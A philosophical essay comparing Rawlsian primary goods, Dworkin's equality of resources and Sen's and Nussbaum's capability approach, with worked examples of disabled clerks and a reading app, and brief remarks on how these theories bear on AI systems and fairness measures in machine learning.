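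In his later work, Rawls expected that constitutional democracies would gradually wear away views that conflict with their principles, so that primary goods would suit most of the views that remained. Kis objects that a theory resting on this expectation can settle disputes among citizens of such democracies, but can't show that democracy is better than its rivals. An AI developer with users under many kinds of government would have the same difficulty recommending primary goods to all of them.

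Among people willing to let others live differently, primary goods are fairly neutral in modest amounts. The monk, the farmer, the hedonist and the professional all have reason to want secure liberties and enough money for food and shelter, even if the monk wants the money to go to his monastery. They disagree about how to rank the goods and whether more is always better. An AI that made sure everyone had enough would favour none of them much. If it kept trying to increase everyone's share, it would suit the professional well and could gradually draw people away from farming.

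## The fetishism objection and the dispute between resources and capabilities

The monk, the farmer, the hedonist and the professional want different things, but all four might be equally healthy. Suppose the professional loses the use of her legs. She still has the same reasons to want money, rights and open careers, but she can do less with them. Sen's objection to Rawls centred on this problem. It began a long dispute between capability theorists, who want to compare what people can do, and resourcists, who think justice should compare only the resources people have.

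### The cheerful man

Sen returns to the disabled man who gets half as much utility as his neighbour from any given sum. Equalising utility gave this man 80 of the 100 they shared, while maximising total utility gave him 20, so equalising looks like the right rule for anyone who wants to help him. Sen then supposes that the man is as happy as his neighbour despite his disability, because he has a jolly disposition, low expectations, or a faith that promises him a reward after death.

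On the earlier figures, an equal split of income gives the neighbour a utility of about 7 and the disabled man about 3.5. Suppose good cheer adds 3.5 to the disabled man's utility at any income. With 50 each, both men now have a utility of about 7, so equalising utility no longer gives the disabled man more than an equal share.

| Rule | Disabled man's share of 100 | His share once he is cheerful |
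|---|---|---|
| Greatest total utility | 20 | 20 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 50 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 |

The utilitarian share stays at 20 because cheerfulness does not change how much utility an extra pound brings him. Rawls's difference principle gives him neither more nor less for being disabled, because the index of primary goods does not include disability.

Disabled people often get more out of extra money than others do, and then a utilitarian would favour them. But Sen needs only the possibility of a disabled man who is contented and bad at turning money into happiness. If we still think this man should have help with getting about, our reason cannot be that he is unhappy, that the money would produce more happiness in his hands, or that he lacks primary goods. Sen's reason is that the man cannot move around, and that people have a claim to certain "basic capabilities". His other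 examples are meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community.

A hedonist can reply that a happy man has no complaint. Sen and Williams answer this sort of reply by arguing that something can be valuable to a person who does not desire it, since someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. The comparison is imperfect, because a man who has accepted his disability need not be afraid of anything. But it can be reasonable to offer him a wheelchair even if he is happy and not mistaken about it.

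### Two clerks on £18,000

Sen's second, more general argument is that Rawls's theory has "an element of 'fetishism'", because it treats goods as advantages in themselves, when the advantage lies in what goods do for people. Utilitarians avoid this mistake by valuing income for the happiness it brings, but Sen thinks they look at the wrong effect, because they count a person's mental reaction to a good and ignore what the good enables her to do.

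Sen saw capabilities as a natural extension of Rawls's thinking. Rawls had defended primary goods by pointing to their uses, but he still measured people's advantage by the goods they held, not by what they could do with them. This would hardly matter if people were very alike. But they differ in health, climate, working conditions, temperament and body size, which affects how much food and cloth they need, so the problem extends beyond a few severe disabilities.

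Suppose two clerks in the same office each take home £18,000 a year, in a country with a poverty line of £15,000. One takes the bus to work. The other uses a wheelchair, so she has to pay for its upkeep and, because the buses have no ramps, for taxis to work.

| | Clerk who takes the bus | Clerk who uses a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home income | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Cost of getting about | £900 | £5,000 |
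| Left for everything else | £17,100 | £13,000 |

If the poverty line already allows for ordinary bus fares, we should subtract only the extra £4,100 from the second clerk's income before comparing it with the line. That leaves £13,900, so she is poor, even though her full income is above the line. She would need an income of £22,100 to have as much left over as her colleague.

Even this correction can miss part of the problem. A taxi will not get her up the stairs to a friend's flat. And if she worked from home and could not afford taxis to go anywhere else, her travel costs would be close to zero and she would seem hardly disadvantaged. Finding out how much poorer disabled people are requires asking what it would cost them to get about as other people do, which is already a question about capabilities.

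### Rawls's replies

Rawls assumed that everyone has normal capacities so that he could first settle what is fair among people who cooperate throughout their lives. Sen replies that a theorist who ignores disability to avoid one error may commit the opposite one.

Rawls also suggested leaving medical needs to the legislative stage. The parties behind the veil of ignorance do not know how common illness and accidents are in their society, but its legislators know this and what treatment costs. In the clerks' town, legislators could pay for ramps on the buses. The second clerk would then pay £900 in fares and perhaps £600 for her chair, and the index of primary goods could stay the same.

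This is a good answer for the clerk, but legislators still need to decide how much to spend and on whom. If they aim to get people back to work and into public life, they are using a capability as their standard, even if they call it something else. The reply also offers little to someone whom no treatment will return to work. Rawls therefore made a large concession in 1982 when he suggested that capabilities might complement primary goods for special needs, though it did not cover ordinary differences such as body size.

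Rawls later countered that capability theorists have to take a stand on which human ends are worth pursuing. Pogge takes Rawls's side in the wider dispute but rejects this argument in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*. Whether either standard is neutral depends on what is on the list. A list of resources can be partisan if it includes access to performances of Verdi or being ruled by pious Catholics, and a list of capabilities can be very general if it includes only things like being well nourished and able to move about, which even a monk needs to do to get to chapel.

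### A coat for Alaska

Pogge thinks capability theorists win too easily because they argue against resourcists who count only income. He argues that a careful resourcist can handle most of the differences Sen says resourcists ignore. If a family feeds its sons better than its daughters, the daughters have fewer resources. Where violent crime is common, people's basic liberties are less secure. Pregnant women need more food, but a resourcist can also count the future child's needs. Many disabilities result from childhood hunger or lack of medical care, and a resourcist can demand compensation for them because they come from an earlier unfair distribution of resources.

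Climate is slightly harder to account for. A person whose best job is selling fast food in San Diego for $900 a month is better off than one whose best job is the same work in Alaska for $910, if the second must spend more than the extra $10 on heating and warm clothes. Pogge admits that Rawls overlooked this. Pogge proposes subtracting the cost of a coat from the Alaskan wage, because anyone would need one to do that job there.

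That leaves natural variation between individuals, which for him includes genetic differences, the results of a person's own choices, and luck such as being struck by lightning. Capability theorists want a public standard of justice to reflect how well each person can convert resources into valuable functionings, while resourcists want it to reflect the needs of human beings in general.

The clerk with the wheelchair may still have a claim. Pogge argues that traffic signals that people can see but not hear suit blind people less well than others, so a society that uses them is not treating blind people equally and should make up for it, for example with free guide dogs. Buses without ramps seem to be the same kind of case.

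The traffic signals are the same for everyone, though, so it is difficult to see how anyone could tell that they treat blind people unequally without asking what a blind pedestrian can do at a crossing. Pogge accepts that capabilities help in choosing which resources to count, and that they can be evidence that something has gone wrong. For instance, if many people above the poverty line are malnourished, the line may be too low. But once society has treated blind people equally, he would not require it to do more, even if they still get around less well than sighted people. A capability theorist would.

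### Stigma, vagueness and unlimited demands

Nobody chooses to be blind, so it may seem unfair to stop there. Pogge answers that nobody chooses to have good eyesight either, so sighted people can complain about losing resources because of a feature they did not choose. Each complaint assumes the metric it is meant to support.

Pogge also gives his opponents a strong argument against Rawls. The parties in the original position know that the people they represent want to succeed in their aims, and that health, energy and intelligence all affect that success. They would therefore want people with the worst natural endowments to get more resources. Pogge avoids this conclusion only by giving up the original position, because he thinks that reasoning from it takes account of what people receive but not of how institutions cause it. He then gives three reasons for keeping individual conversion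 rates out of a public standard of justice.

One is stigma. He argues that, in a capability theory, a woman who cannot walk and wants compensation as a matter of justice has to show that her natural endowments are worse overall than other people's. Her disability alone is not enough, because others have bad memories or bad teeth. We can think of human variety as we think of eye colour, without ranking anyone, but a state that compensated people for inferior endowments would have to rank people officially.

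This is a serious objection to equalising people's capabilities overall. It is much weaker against guaranteeing particular ones, because the clerk then only has to show that she can't get to the office, and nobody needs to ask about her memory. Pogge's alternative may be no less humiliating. Where disabled people have no claim of justice, he would have society help them out of humanity or solidarity, and he says that these duties, however strict, give them no right to the help.

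His second reason is vagueness. Anyone drafting rules for compensation needs to know how much each person should receive or pay. People would have to agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure them and weigh them against one another, and what a person's whole set of natural endowments is worth. Sen thinks it is enough to rank some people's situations and leave others unranked, but Pogge replies that a tax office cannot work with a partial ranking. He asks whether justice requires taxing able-bodied labourers and clerks to bring the physicist Stephen Hawking closer to their level of mobility. The question is hard, though Hawking is not typical of people who need wheelchairs.

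The third is that the demands might have no limit. Some people are so severely disabled that society could always help them a little more by spending more. If justice requires equal capabilities, priority for those with the least, or a minimum for everyone, it seems to require this spending whatever the cost. Pogge illustrates the demand with six people living where food is scarce. One has a fast metabolism and needs 50 percent more food than the others, and the extra food takes six hours of labour a day to produce. He tells the other five that, as a matter of justice, each of them owes him an extra hour's work.

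Pogge finds this claim implausible, though he thinks decent people would do the work. Other readers may not share his reaction. If the man will starve without the food and the others can spare the hour, it sounds odd to say that he is only asking for a kindness. The case is more convincing if each of the five would have to work six hours.

### Equal citizens

Elizabeth Anderson defends a narrower capability theory that avoids some of these problems. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), she argues that people are entitled to whatever capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens of a democracy. She does not ask the state to compensate anyone for natural differences above that threshold. Under her theory, the clerk could claim a wheelchair and a bus she can board, but not help with climbing mountains.

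Anderson had herself used the stigma objection against theories such as Ronald Dworkin's, which would compensate people for disadvantages they would have insured against. She imagined the insulting letters that a state following such theories might send to the people it helped. Pogge points out that a state following Anderson's own theory would have to write similar letters. It would tell wheelchair users that they need special benefits to function as equal citizens. Anderson also suggests that the state might offer plastic surgery to people shunned as ugly, because a free society cannot wholly stop others from shunning them.

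The surgery is an awkward example because it changes the victims to suit the people who shun them. The wheelchair is easier to defend, since a letter saying that the town has no ramps yet and will pay for taxis in the meantime would insult nobody.

Anderson has since argued that principles of justice should normally refer to ends rather than means, which is close to Sen's charge of fetishism. In *Capabilities versus Resources*, Kelleher (2013) also defends capabilities but finds this argument inconclusive. He quotes the economist Louis Kaplow, who turns it against capabilities because they are also means. To illustrate his own doubt, Kelleher adapts Sen's story of three children who want the same flute, one because only she can play it, one because he has no other toys, and one because she made it. If all three had made it together, it would seem fair to give them equal time with it, even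 though they would get very different amounts of music out of it.

Resourcists can say the same about a society's income. Its members produce it together, so each has a claim to a fair share, whatever use they can make of it. Kelleher concludes that the two sides do not really disagree about what matters in life. A resourcist can accept that the clerk is at a disadvantage and that others ought to help her, but denies that her disadvantage is an injustice, because he reserves that word for failures to meet claims that a state may enforce.

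This diagnosis explains why neither side persuades the other with examples of hardship. Kelleher does not think it settles the dispute in the resourcists' favor, however, because fairness among contributors may not be the only ideal of justice. He is not much troubled by vagueness, since the line between safe and dangerous driving is also vague, and laws against drunk driving are still relevant to justice.

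Kelleher proposes avoiding unlimited demands by changing the rule and keeping the metric. Martha Nussbaum thinks justice should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each important capability. Kelleher would instead require citizens to show enough concern for people who fall short, given the other claims on their time and money. He calls this supply-side sufficiency because it sets a standard for those who give help, not for the condition of those who receive it. The five people with normal metabolisms might then owe the sixth some of the extra work, but not whatever amount he needed.

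The proposal shows that a capability theorist can limit what justice demands, but it does not specify how many hours the five owe or how an official should divide a budget.

### Helping one person

If the dispute is about what a state may force people to do, its outcome matters less to a helper who isn't forcing anyone. In Sen's story, Annapurna can hire only one of three people to work in her garden. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini has a debilitating illness that she could use the wages to cure. Sen expects us to favour Rogini. Pogge replies that even if Sen is right, the story belongs to personal ethics and has no bearing on how to design a tax system.

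That seems correct, but an AI assistant with one user is often more like Annapurna than a tax office. If the clerk asks for a route to work, the assistant has to take her wheelchair into account, because directions for the average pedestrian would be useless to her. She doesn't have to prove that she is worse endowed than anyone else, and taxpayers don't have to pay for the help. Pogge's objections have more force for an AI that divides a city's mobility fund, because money spent on one applicant's taxi fares can't go to another applicant.

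### Fairness measures in machine learning

Anderson also argues that some injustices, such as stigma and segregation, are not unequal distributions of resources, and that redistributing resources will not end them. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, applies this argument and Sen's to research on fairness in machine learning. Researchers often ask whether a model is equally accurate for different groups, or whether it gives each group its share of loans or job opportunities.

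Lundgard thinks a good measure of justice should be public, so that anyone can understand and check it, and sensitive to differences between people. Accuracy, like income, is a single number that is easy to compare across groups, but it is only a means to something people care about, and the same amount may be worth much more to one person than to another.

His clearest example is hiring. Suppose a job website sends timed tests to promising applicants, and its designers make sure that groups who have suffered discrimination receive more of them. A blind applicant uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, but the tests do not work with it. The website has treated her generously if we count only the tests sent out, but she cannot complete any of them.

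A resourcist could answer that the designers should count only tests that the applicant can use. Lundgard expects this kind of answer and thinks Sen's objection would apply again to whatever new resource the designers picked. He is probably right, because they would have to find out what she can do with the tests to know which ones are usable. In practice, though, both sides would tell the company to fix the test.

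Lundgard also discusses a text-prediction model that Hashimoto and colleagues presented in 2018. Such models tend to predict Standard American English better than African American English, because their training data contains more of it. The researchers treated accuracy as a resource and applied Rawls's difference principle to it, making the model as accurate as possible for the group it served worst. If one version were right 90 per cent of the time for Standard American English and 60 per cent for African American English, and another were right 80 and 70 per cent of the time, they would choose the second version.

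Some speakers of African American English may want a more accurate model, if only to stop their phones from marking their words as mistakes. Others may use the dialect partly to set themselves apart from the mainstream, and may dislike having a company's software imitate it. The researchers tested the model on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to judge it as if they spoke one dialect or the other. They did not record who the workers were, so the test could not show what real speakers of the dialect wanted.

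The example is better evidence of how researchers borrow from Rawls than of what his theory implies. Lundgard acknowledges that the researchers skipped the principles that come before the difference principle and replaced the primary goods with a single statistic. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of a society, and a messaging app is not part of it.

As an alternative, Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure from Murphy and Gardoni. Designers and the people a system will affect together choose the relevant capabilities, and then indicators for each one. They may convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1. They combine the results, for instance by averaging, and then redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, which they can later raise. For the hiring website, the capabilities might include finishing the test and being able to talk to a human recruiter.

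Consulting blind applicants would very likely have exposed the fault in the test, and that alone is a good reason to do it. Lundgard admits that consultation can be slow and expensive, that a company may consult people without giving them real influence, and that people may undervalue opportunities they have never had.

The procedure can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. If an applicant scores 0 for finishing the test and 1 for each of three other capabilities, her average is 0.75, which may be above the minimum even though she has no chance of getting the job. For the text-prediction model, one of Lundgard's suggested capabilities is having an enjoyable experience, which designers would measure by asking users to rate it. That is closer to utility than to capability, and Sen's cheerful man might give the app the highest rating whether or not it let him write what he wanted.

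## Dworkin's equality of resources

Rawls left health and talents off his list of primary goods, and Pogge would keep natural differences between people out of a public standard of justice. Ronald Dworkin was also a resourcist, but he counted people's bodies and talents among their resources. He set out his theory in "What Is Equality? Part 2" (1981), which starts with people who have similar abilities and differ only in what they want.

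### The auction

Dworkin imagines a group of people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island, where they expect to stay for years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything there and that they should divide the island's resources equally. The division is not equal if, once it is complete, anyone would prefer someone else's bundle of goods to her own. Dworkin calls this the envy test, though a person can feel envious of her neighbour without preferring his bundle.

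Identical bundles would pass the envy test, but Moreira e Silva's *Recursos e Capacidades* gives two reasons why Dworkin wanted something better. First, identical bundles may be impossible to make, because some cows give more milk than others and there may be five cows for six people. Second, even if they could be made, a strict vegetarian might get a cow she has no use for. She would envy nobody, because everyone else would have a cow too, but the bundles would suit meat-eaters better than her.

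Dworkin therefore has an auctioneer give everyone the same number of clamshells, which nobody values for their own sake, and put the whole island up for sale. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

Suppose there are only two castaways: Marta, who mostly wants fruit, and Piet, who prefers livestock. The island has 12 hectares of orchard and 4 of pasture. Each has 100 shells and has decided how many to spend on each kind of land.

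| | Marta | Piet | Total bid | Price per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard (12 hectares) | 80 shells, for 8 hectares | 40 shells, for 4 hectares | 120 | 10 |
| Pasture (4 hectares) | 20 shells, for 1 hectare | 60 shells, for 3 hectares | 80 | 20 |

Neither prefers the other's land, because each had enough shells to buy it and chose differently. An equal split would give each of them 6 hectares of orchard and 2 of pasture. That bundle would also cost 100 shells at these prices, so either could have bought it, but each preferred the land they chose.

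A hectare of pasture costs twice as much as a hectare of orchard because of what both Piet and Marta want. If Piet came to like livestock more and bid 80 shells for pasture, the price would rise to 25, and Marta's 20 shells would buy only 0.8 of a hectare. Her tastes would be the same, but her pasture would now deprive Piet of something he wanted more. Dworkin thought this was the right way to measure how much of the world one person's life uses up. In a passage that the Mises Institute's *dworkin and free market* quotes, he says the measure depends on "how important, in fact, that resource is for others". Prices measure this correctly only if people start with equal purchasing power, which they do not in real markets.

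The auction cannot always satisfy everyone. If the island has one boat and both castaways would give all their shells for it, the loser will envy the winner, unless they can share it by the day. A meat-eater on an island without animals is unlucky, but nobody has treated him unjustly. The auctioneer can also be unfair in ways the envy test misses. If he sells only plots large enough for a mansion, someone who wants a cottage has to pay for land she won't use. Dworkin would therefore sell things in lots that are as small and unrestricted as possible. He adds a principle of independence to protect people from the effects of prejudice, so that racists cannot buy up land to shut black people out.

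In *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property*, Jarrett argues that equality of resources fits common ownership better than private ownership, although people who want to own things together could pool their clamshells in Dworkin's auction.

Once the castaways start to work after the auction, the envy test has to cover jobs and incomes together. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, gives the example of someone who chooses badly paid work in the service of others. By the envy test, she is no worse off than a rich neighbour if she would not want his income along with his job. Likewise, a man who goes half-time to write the history of his town is no worse off than his full-time colleague if he does not prefer the colleague's salary and hours to his own.

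### Gambles and meteorites

Some castaways will do better than others because they work harder, and Dworkin does not object to that. Others will do better because of luck, which he divides into two kinds. Option luck is how a risk turns out when a person should have foreseen it and could have declined it, such as the risk of planting a crop that fails in dry years. Brute luck is how any other risk turns out, such as the risk of a meteorite landing on the barn.

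Dworkin argues that inequalities can be just when they come from option luck, meaning the results of gambles people choose to take. In a passage quoted in *Egalitarianism, option luck*, he says that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and neither could have the kind of life they both preferred. He admits that the distinction between option luck and brute luck may be one of degree. He suggests, for example, that smokers who fall ill may have lost a gamble, which sounds harsh for someone who started smoking at thirteen.

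Insurance connects brute luck and option luck. Suppose two people have the same money and the same chance of developing a disabling illness, and only one of them insures against it. If both fall ill, the illness is brute luck for both, but the uninsured person could have avoided ending up so much poorer than the other. On Dworkin's view, she has no claim to a share of the other's payout.

### What cover people would buy

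A woman born unable to walk never had the chance to insure against it, and nobody can transfer another person's legs to her. Dworkin therefore gives up the envy test for bodies and talents and asks how much insurance people would buy, on average, if they had equal wealth and each thought they were as likely as anyone else to have a given disability. They would know how common the disability was, what help cost, their own values, and how much risk they were willing to take. The state should then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to people who have the disability.

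One of the two clerks on £18,000 a year uses a wheelchair and spends £4,100 more than her colleague on getting about. Suppose one clerk in a hundred needs a wheelchair, and the average person would insure for the whole extra cost. If the scheme costs nothing to run, the premium is 1 per cent of £4,100, or £41 a year. A thousand clerks pay in £41,000, which covers £4,100 for each of the ten who need wheelchairs.

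| | Clerk who takes the bus | Clerk who uses a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home income | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Premium | −£41 | −£41 |
| Payout | £0 | +£4,100 |
| Cost of getting about | −£900 | −£5,000 |
| Left for everything else | £17,059 | £17,059 |

Suppose that engineers develop a powered frame that would let her climb stairs, costing £200,000 a year. Cover would cost each clerk £2,000, about a ninth of their income. Most might prefer to keep the money for the life they would probably lead. If so, the scheme would not pay for the frame, even though the frame would help her.

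Dworkin's insurance scheme gives him an answer to the worry that helping the worst-off could cost without limit. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* (2004), a debate between the philosophers Andrew Williams and Michael Otsuka, Williams thinks this may be a better answer than Rawls's. Rawls came to favour restoring people to the level of normal, fully cooperating citizens, where society could afford it. Williams objects that this standard is vague, because it clearly covers an illness that stops someone working but may or may not cover infertility. Under Dworkin's scheme, whether infertility is covered depends on how much people would pay to insure against it.

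Dworkin applies the same reasoning to low earning power and unemployment, because talents that other people will pay for are resources too. Parr (2022) applies an insurance argument to jobs lost to automation, partly because the usual accounts of why employment matters rely on its contribution to flourishing.

Dworkin auctions land but not people's labour. If labour were auctioned too, a surgeon whose time was in great demand would have to outbid everyone else to have an afternoon off, and Dworkin thought this would enslave the talented. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and argues that abandoning the envy test at this point leaves an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians cannot justify.

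The scheme answers an important part of Sen's complaint about conversion. Under it, the clerk in the wheelchair has fewer resources than her colleague on the same salary, and Sen's cheerful man has fewer than his neighbour, however happy he is. But it compensates people only up to the level they would have insured for, and only for what they themselves lack. It therefore doesn't cover obstacles outside the person, such as a steep hill or a custom that keeps women off bicycles, although these also affect what people can do.

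### People who insure and still lose

Otsuka objects that equal insurance is not enough for equality. No reasonably priced policy makes going blind as good as keeping one's sight. Someone who buys the best cover available and then goes blind will still prefer a sighted person's body and bank balance to her own. If the envy test applied to body and bank balance together, it would require enormous transfers to people whom no sum could fully compensate. Otsuka thinks equality of resources really implies this, and that the result would be "mutually shared misery".

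Dworkin replied that equality of resources requires people to face equal risks, not to be equally well off once they know how the risks turned out. Otsuka objects with an example. Everyone faces the same chance of a horrible mental illness, and the only insurance available is very expensive and pays for a treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a complete cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks this change brings society much closer to equality of resources. Dworkin thinks society is no closer than before, because everyone had an equal opportunity to insure both before and after the discovery.

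Williams defends Dworkin by distinguishing two senses of justice. In the first, principles of justice guide decisions about who gets what, so facts that nobody can change are neither just nor unjust. In the second, the state of the world can be just or unjust, including the parts nobody can change. In this second sense, a world with the cure may well be more just, and there would be something wrong with a man who was glad that no cure existed because he would otherwise have to help pay for it. Dworkin's theory uses the first sense, so it doesn't have to judge whether a world with the cure is more just. That seems a fair reply, although it means accepting that two people can have equal resources in Dworkin's sense when one is desperately ill and the other is not.

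Otsuka also argues that if equal risk were all that mattered, there would be no objection to handing out the clamshells, which serve as money in the auction, by lottery and letting people insure against a bad draw. Yet Dworkin had said that the auction would have no appeal if people came ashore with different amounts of money.

### Whether capabilities are something else

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), which reprints the 1981 paper, Dworkin argued that Sen's capabilities were not a real alternative to his own theory. According to Gebert's thesis on measures of advantage, the argument is that equalising elementary capabilities, such as being well nourished, healthy and sheltered, means making sure that people have enough food, housing and physical strength, which are all resources if the body counts as one. More complex capabilities, such as self-respect and taking part in the life of the community,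 depend on factors that no distribution of resources controls. Dworkin thought that if these are included, equality of capabilities "collapses into equality of welfare".

Dworkin defines equality of welfare as the view on which society transfers resources until no further transfer would make people more equal in welfare, a definition Arneson quotes in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*. Dworkin rejected this view, chiefly because it would have others pay for people's expensive tastes.

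Andrew Williams replied in "Dworkin on Capability" (2002) with the case of Ann and Bob, twins with the same health, talents, education and money. Both want a successful career and a family with someone of the opposite sex. In their society, most men put their jobs first and most women are content to run the home. Bob can easily find a wife who will look after the children while he works, but Ann will struggle to find a husband willing to do even half the childcare. The twins have equal resources and the same ambitions, but unequal capabilities.

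The reply did not persuade Dworkin, and his response to another critic, G. A. Cohen, contains an answer to it. Clayton reports that Dworkin counted other people's preferences not as resources but as some of the facts that determine what it is fair for someone to have. Marta has no complaint when she pays more for pasture because Piet likes livestock, and perhaps Ann has no complaint either.

That is hard to be comfortable with when the burden falls on women and hardly ever on men. Browne and Stears, in *Capabilities, Resources and Systematic Injustice*, argue that Dworkin's principle of independence, suitably developed, allows resourcists to recognise and address structural inequalities between the sexes. This should help Ann if men expect to be waited on because they look down on women, but it is less clear that it helps her if men simply love their jobs.

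Even if Dworkin is right that Ann suffers no injustice, Williams has shown that equality of capabilities and equality of resources can give different answers. Ann's complaint is also about more than welfare. If Bob never meets anyone he wants to marry, neither twin gets the life they wanted, but Bob had a much better chance of it. Moreira e Silva sides with Dworkin and treats capabilities as a variant of resources, which is plausible for food and shelter but not for Ann's case.

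### Whose values count

Dworkin's scheme requires information about how common each misfortune is, what help costs, and how much insurance people would choose, but no official view of which lives are worth living. *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton 2002) contrasts it with primary goods and capabilities, which require people to show that they lack something on a list. Dworkin's envy test instead lets each person judge by her own values whether she is worse off. Moreira e Silva, for example, has bronchitis, which rules out a career as a swimmer, but he is owed no compensation because he wants to be a philosopher.

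Some people need help even though they would not change places with anyone. Gebert imagines a giant who likes being a giant but is cold because he needs more than other people to keep warm. Similarly, many women are glad that they can bear children and do not envy men, but it still seems fair to give them maternity leave. A capability theorist can say that the giant lacks the capability to keep warm. People in Dworkin's insurance market might well buy cover for heating bills and maternity leave, but that insurance would help the giant and the women whether or not they thought they were worse off than others.

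The insurance scheme also leaves less to individual choice than the auction, where Marta chose her own land. Dworkin would ideally match compensation to the insurance each person would have bought, but he uses the average because nobody can know what that is. A woman who would have insured for twice the average gets only the average, and one who would have bought no insurance still pays the tax.

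Even the average is difficult to estimate. Clayton warns that it is so hard to judge what people would have done in imaginary markets that citizens might lose confidence that their society is just, whereas Rawls's primary goods are at least workable in public. An AI that divided a city's mobility fund could ask residents what they would pay each year for cover against losing the use of their legs, and set the budget accordingly, without a theory of why mobility is good for people. But most residents would answer already knowing that they could walk, whereas Dworkin's imaginary market assumes that people don't know whether they have a disability.

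## What capabilities are and who decides which ones count

In Dworkin's imaginary market, people's own choices determine which misfortunes society should insure against. Capability theorists have no such market. They need a way to describe everything open to a person and a way to decide which parts of it count.

### Ruth and the reading aid

Sen gave capabilities a mathematical form in *Commodities and Capabilities*, and London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt his model to people whose lives an AI system affects. It has four ingredients:

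- *x* is a bundle of goods, which a person chooses from the set *X* of all the bundles she can get. Money and books belong here, and so does information about how to use a gadget.
- *c* stands for her personal characteristics, such as her eyesight and whether she has learned to read.
- *s* stands for the conditions of her society, such as its bus routes and its customs about where women may go. London and Heidari added this to Sen's version.
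- *f* is a pattern of use, meaning one way of putting the goods to work. *F* is the set of all the patterns available to her.

Together these yield a list of functionings, *b*:

*b = f(x; s, c)*

Her capability set, *Q*, contains every *b* that she could reach by some choice of goods and some pattern of use:

*Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F}*

At any moment she can choose *x* and *f* but not *c* or *s*. Over several years she might change *c* and *s*, for example by learning Braille or campaigning for a better bus service.

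Suppose Ruth is 78 and can no longer see well enough to read print. She has £40 a week left after paying her bills. Someone will read to her for £20 an hour, and a return taxi to her sister's house costs £20. Then a company releases an AI app that photographs a page and reads it aloud, for £5 a week. Ruth has time to listen for up to 20 hours a week.

| Hours of reading | Visits to her sister | Weekly cost without the app | Weekly cost with the app |
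|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | £40 | £5 |
| 1 | 1 | £40 | £25 |
| 0 | 2 | £40 | £40 |
| 20 | 1 | £420 | £25 |
| 20 | 2 | £440 | £45 |

Every combination that costs £40 or less is in Ruth's capability set. Without the app, the set contains only the first three. With it, she can also read for 20 hours and visit her sister once. She still can't read for 20 hours and make two visits in the same week, although she could do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example of the same problem, a poor single parent who can hold down a job or look after her children properly, but not both.

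The app enlarged *X* by adding something Ruth could buy, and *F* by giving her a new way to use the books on her shelves. It did not improve her eyesight. The app would not help her read at all if she were also deaf, and it would help her less if publishers locked their e-books against such software.

We can easily tell that Ruth's capability set has grown, because she kept all her old options and gained new ones. Two sets are harder to compare when each contains an option the other lacks.

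### Sen's refusal to write a list

Many capabilities hardly matter, such as the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others, such as the ability to pollute, are bad. Sen usually says that the capabilities that count are freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value".

Khader and Kosko find three possible meanings in the phrase "reason to value". Ruth may have reason to value reading because she has thought about it and concluded that it is valuable, because she would conclude this after proper reflection or public discussion, or because reading is valuable whatever she thinks. The first meaning is close to a desire theory of well-being and the third to an objective list, so which one Sen had in mind matters to anyone who hoped that capabilities would avoid the dispute between those theories.

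Sen leaves both the choice of capabilities and their weights to public reasoning. If a town can afford either reading apps or taxis, for instance, its residents should discuss how much reading matters compared with seeing family. He has selected particular capabilities for his own studies, but he objects to a "canonical list" that theorists draw up without public discussion, because it could impose one view of the good life on everyone. He has never explained in detail how the discussion should work.

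Byskov counts at least 14 methods in the literature for selecting capabilities. One proposal for weighting them is to measure how much each contributes to people's life satisfaction. That would give a town usable weights, but it would also treat capabilities as a means to happiness, so Sen's cheerful man would again seem to need no help.

Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that the gap is a problem only for people who misread Sen. They say the usual reading simply replaces utility with capability in the old formula for social welfare. If they are right, Sen never meant to give governments a new quantity to add up, and an AI developer who wants a quantity to maximise will not find one in his work.

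### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen's position is too vague for Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, who thinks that a theory of justice has to say what people are entitled to. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that it requires ten capabilities:

1. Life of a normal length.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity, which covers moving about freely, safety from assault, sexual satisfaction and choice about having children.
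4. Senses, imagination and thought, with the education and freedom of expression they need.
5. Emotions, such as love, grief and justified anger, without fear stunting their development.
6. Practical reason, or being able to form a conception of the good and think critically about one's plans.
7. Affiliation, which means living with and caring about other people, and having the social bases of self-respect.
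8. Living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political, through participation, and material, through property and decent work.

A society is fully just only if it guarantees everyone a threshold level of each of the ten capabilities. More of one does not make up for too little of another. This avoids the fault in Lundgard's scoring procedure, where a good average could hide a score of zero.

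Nussbaum's main argument against Sen is that promoting freedom in general is incoherent, because one person's freedom often limits another's. If rich people may give as much as they like to political campaigns, poor people's votes are worth less. Laws against marital rape and sexual harassment restrict men, and many men have complained about them in the name of liberty. A government therefore has to judge some freedoms central, some trivial and some bad.

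She does not think asking people how much they want each freedom would settle this. Some motorcyclists would pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote. Yet she considers voting a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet a minor matter.

In a discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself but that people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms contain an injustice in their definition. An employer's freedom to discriminate by race, for example, has no good use.

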